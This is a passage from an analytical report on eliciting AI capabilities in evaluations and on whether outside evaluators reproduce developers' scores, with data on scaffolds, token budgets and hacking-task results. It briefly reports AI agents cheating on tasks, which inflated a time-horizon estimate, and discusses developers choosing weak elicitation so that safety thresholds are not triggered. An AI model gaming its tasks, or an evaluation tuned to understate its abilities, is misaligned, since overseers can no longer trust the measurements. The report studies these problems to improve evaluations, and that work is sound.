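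Discretion over elicitation also weakens rules that look firm. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy that METR had studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model scores 50%, and the model scores 45% after two weeks of elicitation but would score 52% after four. If the developer can choose when to stop, it can effectively choose whether the safeguards apply. It may do so without intending to be dishonest, because staff who hope for a low score will be more easily convinced that two weeks of work is enough.

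Honest researchers have trouble with missing details too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit because papers reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and readers couldn't tell why. The difference might have come from the scaffold, the sampling settings, the choice of questions or the version of the scoring software. Readers who can't explain such a difference can't judge whether either team elicited the model well.

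*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation based on evaluations can be effective only if evaluators make their assumptions explicit. Relying on a low score means assuming, among other things, that nobody who matters will get much more out of the model. A regulator who sees only the score can't question that assumption or ask for evidence of it.

### Stating a judgment without fixing it for everyone

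The need for flexibility is a convincing argument against one permanent procedure for the whole field, but a much less convincing reason for a team not to disclose its own decisions. A team can choose a method that suits the model and still write down its choice before it sees the results.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. An elicitation team that preregistered its budget and stopping rule could still depart from the plan, for example if transcripts revealed a broken tool in the final week, as long as it recorded the reason. Reviewers would then know which decisions the team made in advance and which after seeing the scores.

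Minimum requirements, such as the basic fine-tuning in Anthropic's 2025 policy, are another way to combine rules with judgment. An outdated minimum is too easy to meet, but it doesn't prevent anyone from doing better work. A company under pressure may do only the minimum, so this approach works best when the company must also explain why it thinks the minimum was enough.

Rules of either kind will need updating, and the timing matters. METR warned that if developers revise an evaluation after a model has crossed a threshold, the public may no longer be able to hold them to their commitments. Developers could face intense pressure to design a new test that gives the result they want. METR wanted independent experts, and the public where possible, to examine new evaluations rigorously. The same precaution makes sense for elicitation rules. A developer should be free to change its stopping rule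 between models, but a change made halfway through an evaluation needs a much better explanation.

Based on the table, the practices that most need fixed rules already have them in at least one guideline. METR's rule on repeated runs and the Network's rules on separate data and record-keeping could apply to almost any evaluation, and other organisations have little reason to leave them vague. The choice of prompts and scaffolds should remain open to judgment, but teams should record what they tried. For deciding when to stop, a rule that each team sets in advance seems better than a universal number or no number.

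Even when a team writes down its judgments, a reviewer needs expertise to assess them. If a team reports that it stopped after ten revisions without a gain, a reviewer can see that it followed its plan, but to judge whether the revisions were good, the reviewer has to know what else the team could have tried.

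## How much do elicitation choices change a result?

The published guidelines leave most decisions about prompts and scaffolds to the evaluator's judgment. Experiments that vary the elicitation while keeping the model fixed show how much a poor choice can change a result, and whether the guidelines would have helped a team avoid that choice.

### Agents that stop too soon

A case study from June 2026 found that AI agents often used much less feedback than they were allowed when improving a piece of work. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had to write instructions that a second model followed to write poems. A third model scored the poems by preferences that the agent had to work out. The agent could request a limited number of scores, from 100 to 10,000, and could submit its final instructions at any time.

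The researchers first changed the prompt by telling the agent that the task was learnable and that instructions with near-perfect scores existed, and by adding general advice, such as running controlled comparisons. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, the reassurance raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale. With Opus 4.6 and both additions to the prompt, the agent learned more from each score but didn't ask for more scores.

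They then changed the scaffold, to get agents to use more of a 10,000-score budget:

| Change to the scaffold | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to work harder each time it submits | In 13 of 15 runs the agent declared that it had nothing left to try, usually with much of its budget unspent |
| Block the final submission until the agent has spent 95% of the budget | Agents used up the budget by scoring old instructions again in large batches |
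| Replace the agent with a fresh one at each submission, and pass on its notes | Among the best results |
| Condense the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | Among the best results |

The prompt and the fresh agents together roughly doubled the result at every budget. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents, didn't help, and neither did a long instruction to try really hard.

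A team following METR's protocol would have read the transcripts of these runs and noticed agents quitting early. It would probably then have tried the obvious remedy of telling the agent to keep going, which was one of the changes that worked badly. The guidance described so far doesn't suggest the solutions, which were to bring in a fresh agent or assure the model that a task is possible.

The reassurance was also partly a hint, because it included the score that good instructions could reach. An attacker wouldn't know that score, but could still tell a model that a task is possible without knowing whether it is. The researchers compared their methods on the same five judges that produced the headline result, without the separate test set that METR and the International Network ask for. The gain appeared with all five judges, so a doubling is unlikely to be luck, but the exact size of the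 gain is less certain.

Agents quit early on other tests too. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), by METR's joelbkr, cites PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small model. Several leading models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that the extra hours would have helped, since an agent may keep working because it is making progress.

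### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

In other cases the evaluator's token or turn limit stops the agent. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), UK AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with much higher limits than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Models released from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra budget than older ones.

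Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and each doubling adds four points. It would solve about 37% with 50 million tokens, but would need a billion to gain another 17 points. An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million would greatly underestimate what the model can do, and may never have a large enough budget to find its true maximum.

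The effect is larger when the result is a time horizon. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, defines the horizon as the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the most capable models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

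METR's 2024 rule would have led a team to the better setting here on all but the shortest tasks. UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. METR's minimum is twice what a person would cost, so if human labor costs $100 an hour, it allows at least $60 for any task that takes a person 18 minutes or more. METR's exception for runs that look hopeless could still have led the team to stop some runs too early, because a run may fail for 10 million tokens and then succeed.

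The International Network cites the UK work but doesn't set a token budget, so a team relying only on that document could have stopped at 2.5 million tokens and reported the limit correctly. UK AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. That would give evaluators a rule that doesn't depend on wages or token prices.

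A flat curve needs interpretation because models can level off for different reasons. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau among seven models released up to February 2026. In later tests on The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. The oldest probably couldn't get any further, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

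### Where more computing helps less

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reports those later tests, also covers subjects other than hacking. It tests six models on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, with five runs per task in each condition, and measures three changes separately. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

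| Benchmark | Raising the token limit above typical published levels | Letting the model submit repeatedly | Splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

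The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On the two programming benchmarks, the paper finds small gains from higher token limits, while UK AISI's follow-up finds a gain of about 25% for the same kind of work. A higher limit helps most when the old one was too low, and the follow-up starts from 1 million tokens. The paper starts from the top of the range that evaluators typically use, about 7 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

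The other two columns depend on generous scoring. The researchers counted a success if any of the model's answers was correct, even if the model had no way of knowing which one. That suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but not medical diagnosis. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

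On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit answers repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't.

Anthropic's one-in-ten rule from 2023 would have captured much of the benefit of separate attempts, which METR deliberately excludes by averaging. None of the documents covers when to give a model feedback on its answers, so a team would have to work that out itself.

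Newer models gained less from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A team that learned to split its budget across several attempts on last year's models could therefore under-elicit this year's. Even within computer security, the benefit of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench's hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work.

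### Training and scaffolds

In March 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure the effect of post-training, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

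The 5% figure was probably too low, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But the comparison supports METR's advice to train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. Anthropic's 2025 policy made similar fine-tuning a minimum requirement. Released models have usually had this training already. A team that starts from raw weights would find that the guidance calls for the training but doesn't explain how to do it.

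Training of this kind can be cheap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some enhancements improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic's 1% rule from 2023 would have required evaluators to consider them.

METR's own improvements had a much larger effect in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). The task was to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on a graphics chip. In the original KernelBench study, the best results from three models made the code 1.05 times as fast on average. With the same three models, METR made it 1.81 times as fast.

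METR's agent had programming manuals, tested its code and built on its more successful attempts. It made up to 300 attempts per problem and spent as much as $35, compared with less than $1 in the original study. Scores were still rising after 200 attempts. METR credits mainly the scaffold and prompts, but it also changed the number of attempts and removed 45 unsuitable tasks, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

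The project took about four weeks of one engineer's time, close to the month that METR's protocol allows. A team following the protocol would have known that $1 per problem was far too little, but not how to build the agent. METR kept the agent's code private out of concern about misuse, so other evaluators can't copy it as they can Triframe.

In a small additional test, METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions. This closed almost all of the gap with the newer o3-mini on 14 fresh problems. An evaluator who used only prompts would have missed this. METR's protocol mentions fine-tuning, but many outside teams can't do it or don't try.

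### Do commercial scaffolds do better?

In February, METR (2026) tested whether developers' own coding products, which they put a lot of work into, get more out of a model than research scaffolds do. It ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, another research scaffold.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to see how much the results depended on chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit to 32 million barely changed its result.

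One reason may be that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve results.

In this test, a team using METR's general-purpose scaffolds could have matched the commercial products. METR also read transcripts of runs in which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces. Without that check, the products would have looked worse than they were.

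The choice between scaffolds may still matter. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a team that used either scaffold for both models would have underestimated one of the models.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Researchers disagree about how far such results generalise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold, which they call the harness, often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with a standard scaffold. Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it ran in Claude Code instead.

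That gain is much larger than any METR saw with the same model and product, although METR used different tasks and compared against a different scaffold. Zhang and colleagues took most of their examples from other people's reports, and people are more likely to publicise a scaffold that adds ten points than one that adds nothing.

Bulut (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Model or Scaffold?*, which analysed public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Most models on the leaderboard appear with only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate their effects, so Bulut used 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. Models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%.

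*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) points the same way across many benchmarks, with differences between models 5.2 times as large as those between scaffolds.

Both sides could be right. The leaderboard Bulut used covers almost three years of submissions, so it includes weak and strong models, and differences between them will be large. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability.

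Shares of variation also matter less to a safety evaluator than to someone choosing which model to buy. The evaluator has one model and wants to know how much better it could do. Bulut's estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.92 between scaffolds, measured in log-odds. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to

1 / (1 + *e*^−0.92) ≈ 72%

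So a factor that explains only 14% of the variation could still move a model across a safety threshold.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, with one company's agent, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent and 38–39% with two others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models with several scaffolds for this reason. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research.

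None of the six documents includes a rule such as "try at least three scaffolds", though one would be easy to write. A team that tried several would also need enough data to choose between them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's result by 4 tasks out of 15, while chance alone could account for about 2. METR's rule on repeated runs would help a team avoid picking a scaffold that only scored well by chance.

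### What academic papers disclose

Readers can allow for weak elicitation only if they know about it. *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared each paper's best model with the best one available at the time, using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

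The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

This gap reflects the choice of model, not the elicitation. The figures on disclosure are more relevant here:

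- Of 524 full papers on models that could reason at length, 21% said whether the reasoning mode was on.
- Only 5.6% of full papers on models that could use tools said whether the models had any.
- Just 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied.

Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A clinician who reads that AI fails at diagnosis usually can't tell whether the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning.

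The audit didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how much the results would have changed with better elicitation. It includes an illustration in which nine successive downgrades reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. Four of the nine also switch to a different model, and six are estimates based on related comparisons, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of elicitation on a single model.

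The International Network's rule on recording settings would fix most of the disclosure problem, though not the weak settings themselves.

### Which choices move scores most

These experiments use different models, tasks and measures, so their effects can't be ranked exactly. The largest effects came from correcting something clearly inadequate, such as a raw model without post-training, a budget of $1 per problem, or a token limit that ended long tasks early. Once a team had a post-trained model, a reasonable scaffold and a generous budget, further changes to the scaffold usually made less difference. The agents that quit early are an exception, because their set-up looked reasonable but a few changes still doubled the result.

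The older guidance specified some of the choices that matter most. METR's 2024 budget rule and Anthropic's figure of ten tries would have prevented several of the underestimates described here. Later guidance omits both numbers, although newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did. A team following any of the documents would have known to look for better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but would have had to find them on its own.

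## Do outside teams reproduce developers' results?

Experiments that vary scaffolds and budgets show how much elicitation can change a score. Testing whether people can learn the skill from written guidance would require keeping the scaffold and budget the same while changing the team.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare a team from the developer with an outside team that had only published guidance to work from. Both would get the same model, tasks, access, working time and computing budget. A third party would keep the test tasks secret and score the final runs, and neither team would learn the other's result until both had finished.

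If the developer's team did better, it might have private knowledge or better engineers. A second outside team that also received the developer's internal notes would help separate these explanations. Suppose the developer's team scores 60%, the outside team with only published guidance scores 48%, and the outside team with the notes scores 57%. Nine points of the 12-point gap would then come from knowledge that the developer had written down but not published. The other three could come from skill that nobody has written down, or from luck.

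Chance alone could easily produce a gap of more than three points between two teams' scores. If the test has 200 tasks and the teams get different results on a fifth of them, the gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. Scores may also vary from team to team. If equally qualified outside teams typically score 5 points above or below their average, one team's score is weak evidence of how outside teams do in general, while the average of five teams would typically be off by only about 2 points. At METR's 2024 allowance of up to $2 million per evaluation, one developer team and five outside teams could cost up to $12 million.

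No published study appears to have run such a test. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports, but it examines whether companies acted on the findings, not whether their staff could get the same results. It found no specific public response to 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. The lack of a public response doesn't show whether a company's own team saw the same thing.

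Few models have both a developer's score and an outside team's score to compare. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found outside evaluations in only eight of them. In 22 reports, the developers had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so an apparent difference between two models might come from different test set-ups.

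### Replication, according to the Frontier Model Forum

Outsiders can also rerun a developer's own tests, which is much cheaper than a full experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this replication testing. When the risks are high and funding allows, assessors might rerun whole sets of evaluations with identical prompts and scoring. More commonly, they rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

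Assessors need technical skill, knowledge of the risk in question and independence from the developer. They may also need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these are often hard to obtain. Replication often reveals mistakes in the original test, biased scoring, or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

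The Frontier Model Forum warns that perfect reproducibility may be infeasible where techniques would reveal sensitive information, or where they depend on a company's intellectual property or on infrastructure it can't share securely. These are likely the results outsiders most need to check. If a developer gets 45% with public tools and 55% with a secret fine-tuning method, outsiders can reproduce the 45% but have to take the 55% on trust. If the developer reports only the 45%, outsiders can't tell whether it had a better method.

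Replication with identical prompts also doesn't test elicitation, because outsiders copy any weakness in the developer's prompts. Assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods come closer to a fair test. The Frontier Model Forum, which describes this kind of assessment, says that it requires strong elicitation skills and that few people combine those skills with deep knowledge of a dangerous field. But these outsiders often choose their own tasks too, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the developer's.

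The guidance on replication doesn't say how close two scores must be for one to count as reproducing the other. For example, a developer might report 47% on 200 tasks, below a threshold of 50%, and an outside team might get 51%. The results agree within the margin of error, so the outside team has reproduced the score, but its own result is above the threshold.

### Where the scores agree

Outside teams reproduce developers' scores well on tests in which the model only has to answer questions. Epoch AI compared eight published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that are hard for anyone without graduate training.

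| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though a gap would have had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be so. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so its figure comes from another evaluator that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI did, and the developers' lead averaged about one point across all seven. If neither side had an advantage, developers would come out ahead in at least six of seven comparisons about 6% of the time. Developers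 may therefore have an edge, but one too small to matter for most purposes.

Matching a developer's score on this test isn't strong evidence of skill at elicitation, because skilled elicitation can add little to the score. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the test has so few questions.

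Some developers publish instructions that make their results easier to reproduce. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran the Chinese company's open-weight model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To check for faults, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It then used a prompt from Z.ai's public model page for three other sets of mathematics problems, on which scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

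The prompt is only a few lines instructing the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. An experienced evaluator would have had no particular reason to invent that format, but anyone who read the model page could copy it. For this model and this kind of task, some of the elicitation came from a written instruction.

Outside teams sometimes choose not to use a developer's published evaluation method. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reran rival models to check its own testing software. The results differed from 18 published scores by a median of about two points, but two programming results differed by roughly 13. One was for Dream-7B, which scored 44.5% on the HumanEval benchmark in the rerun, compared with the 57.9% its developers had reported. The outside researchers knew that Dream-7B's developers had released evaluation scripts that generate or process answers differently,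 but they used one method for every model to keep the comparison consistent.

An outside team can also reproduce a developer's score but reject the developer's conclusion. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result but judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier, largely because CAISI used different benchmarks, including some that weren't public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly.

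### When the model has to act

The gaps are larger on agentic tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has some of the clearest comparisons. CAIS, a nonprofit with no connection to the government's CAISI, tested models on 731 programming tasks with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and no other tools. It also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, the company's own scaffold.

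| Model | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

With the plain scaffold, the outsiders scored 7 to 16 points below OpenAI. Switching to Codex closed 58% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 77% for the mini version and 98% for nano. Codex is open source, so outside teams can use it without special help.

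The remaining gap is between 0.3 and 3.7 points, always in OpenAI's favour. On a test of this size, two runs that disagree on a fifth of the tasks could differ by about 3 points by chance. CAIS also hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub to stop agents from looking up the real fix. CAIS doesn't say whether OpenAI had done the same. If OpenAI hadn't, some of its lead could come from agents looking up answers.

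With the same plain scaffold, the outsiders matched Anthropic's result on Opus 4.5 and beat it by 3.3 points on Opus 4.6, although that gap is also close to the limit of what chance could produce. One plausible explanation for the difference from the OpenAI results is that OpenAI trained its models with the tools in Codex, and they do worse without them. But when METR tested GPT-5 on other tasks, it found no significant advantage for Codex over METR's own scaffold, so outsiders don't always need the developer's product.

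Two outside teams' scores can differ from each other by more than either differs from the developer's. Wombatech, a site that compares published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 59.1% in a June 2026 ranking from Scale AI, the company that created the benchmark. That is slightly above OpenAI's own figure and 8.6 points above the CAIS result with Terminus-2. Scale AI also used a standard scaffold, so one outside team's low score with generic tools is poor evidence that other outside teams can't do better.

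A team can sometimes measure its own earlier under-elicitation. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested the most important models. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The new scaffold includes a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style, both with public specifications. Epoch AI chose these tools because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces and had barely changed over several generations of models. The higher scores suggest that the earlier ones were too low and that Epoch AI could improve them with public information, but it changed three things at once and doesn't say how much each one helped.

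The set of tasks can also differ slightly. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. The effect on scores is normally tiny. For GPT-5 mini, Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks would lower a score of 59.9% to 59.8%.

GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems both in a plain outside scaffold and in OpenAI's web application, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two runs solved eight different problems between them, so each solved two that the other missed. However, OpenAI's staff weren't trying to get the best result from the web application, so this compares an outsider's scaffold with a commercial product rather than with the work of the developer's elicitation team.

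### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

The most striking pair of results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, so they read its attempts (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). They found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

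The staff turned on two settings in OpenAI's programming interface. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has since tested OpenAI's models both ways. Its standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "provider adapter" uses the features that the developer designed for keeping track of long tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that aren't public:

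| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap remained with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026).

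GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 97% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, but a careful evaluator could reasonably have concluded from the standard column that its limit was a little under 70%. In that column, from medium effort upwards, the gain from each step shrinks from 16 points to about 5 and then about 3. A plateau under one scaffold therefore doesn't show that the model would level off at the same score under another.

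More computing doesn't explain the difference either. At maximum effort, the standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $17,000.

But none of this is evidence that outsiders lack skill, because ARC Prize, which got both of the GPT-6 Astra scores, is itself an outside team. It keeps the standard set-up because it wants to compare all models through the same minimal interface and believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The gap shows the error that can result from using a score designed for ranking models to estimate how much one of them can do. Nobody has published a contest in which OpenAI's staff and an outside team both tried to get the highest score from the same model.

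The case shows that written knowledge can be kept in a developer's own documentation, where an evaluator who read only general guidelines on elicitation could easily miss it. OpenAI documents both settings for programmers who use its interface, and now recommends them for anyone comparing models. Two teams would apply "retain reasoning" and "use compaction" in much the same way, so these are specified practices, although they apply to one company's products. Recognising that the settings were the problem also required knowing how OpenAI trains its models to work. OpenAI says other evaluators have made the same mistake on public benchmarks.

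The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. This is a disadvantage for safety work, because an evaluator who uses the adapter gets a better score but can't fully check how the model achieved it.

Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reported scoring 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Opus 5 using its own method, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The company is promoting its own product, and the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. If the result holds on games that nobody could practise on, it would be a good example of outsiders, without the developer's help, eliciting far more than a standard test does. It still wouldn't show that they had beaten Anthropic's best effort, because the listed score didn't come from such an effort.

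### Pairs are rarest where they matter most

Nearly all of these pairs come from public benchmarks, on which developers want high scores. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score and try less hard, so an outside team might score higher despite having less access. Close agreement on science questions therefore may not carry over to tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

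Before a release, developers and outsiders often test the same model on different tasks. In 2026, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three of ten (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). OpenAI tests on its own simulated networks, where GPT-5.5 does better when the scaffold uses compaction. Because the networks differ, AISI's results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

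Ten runs would be too few for a useful comparison anyway. If OpenAI had tried UK AISI's network ten times, it would have needed at least eight successes for the usual statistical test to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Two teams can get different results from identical runs if they score them differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once staff excluded successes that came from cheating. If a developer had published the first figure and an outside team the second, the twofold gap would seem to reflect how well each had elicited the model, even though it came from different definitions of success.

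Private help from developers is also becoming more common, which makes it harder to learn how well the published documents work alone. Since May 2026, OpenAI has said that it shares specific guidance on maximum elicitation with outside evaluators and asks them to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. This should improve the evaluations, but readers won't know how much of a strong result came from OpenAI's advice. An evaluator could measure this with little extra work by recording the best score it can get from public documents before reading the guidance.

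### What caused the gaps

| Gap | Size | Likely cause | Could public material have closed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 36 points | A scaffold meant for comparing models | Yes, with two documented settings |
| GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Pro, plain scaffold | 16 points | Mostly the scaffold | Mostly, since Codex closed 12 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Pro, Codex | 4 points | Chance, protection against cheating, or settings that OpenAI didn't publish | Unknown |
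| Dream-7B on HumanEval | 13 points | A decision to treat all models alike | Probably, with the developer's scripts |
| GLM-5.2 on mathematics, without Z.ai's prompt | 5–10% | A missing prompt | Yes, from the model page |

Compute is a likely cause of some other differences in scores. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counting most input tokens at a reduced rate. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens plus 20 million that the model rereads from memory, and models hardly ever reach the limit. Any team with enough money could use the larger budget, so the difference in budgets isn't a difference in skill.

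Outsiders may also be testing something slightly different from what the developer tested. Epoch AI found that which company hosted an open model was the biggest source of variation in its results. Some hosts cut answers off early. One didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. An outsider who didn't know this could spend weeks improving prompts and still score far below the developer.

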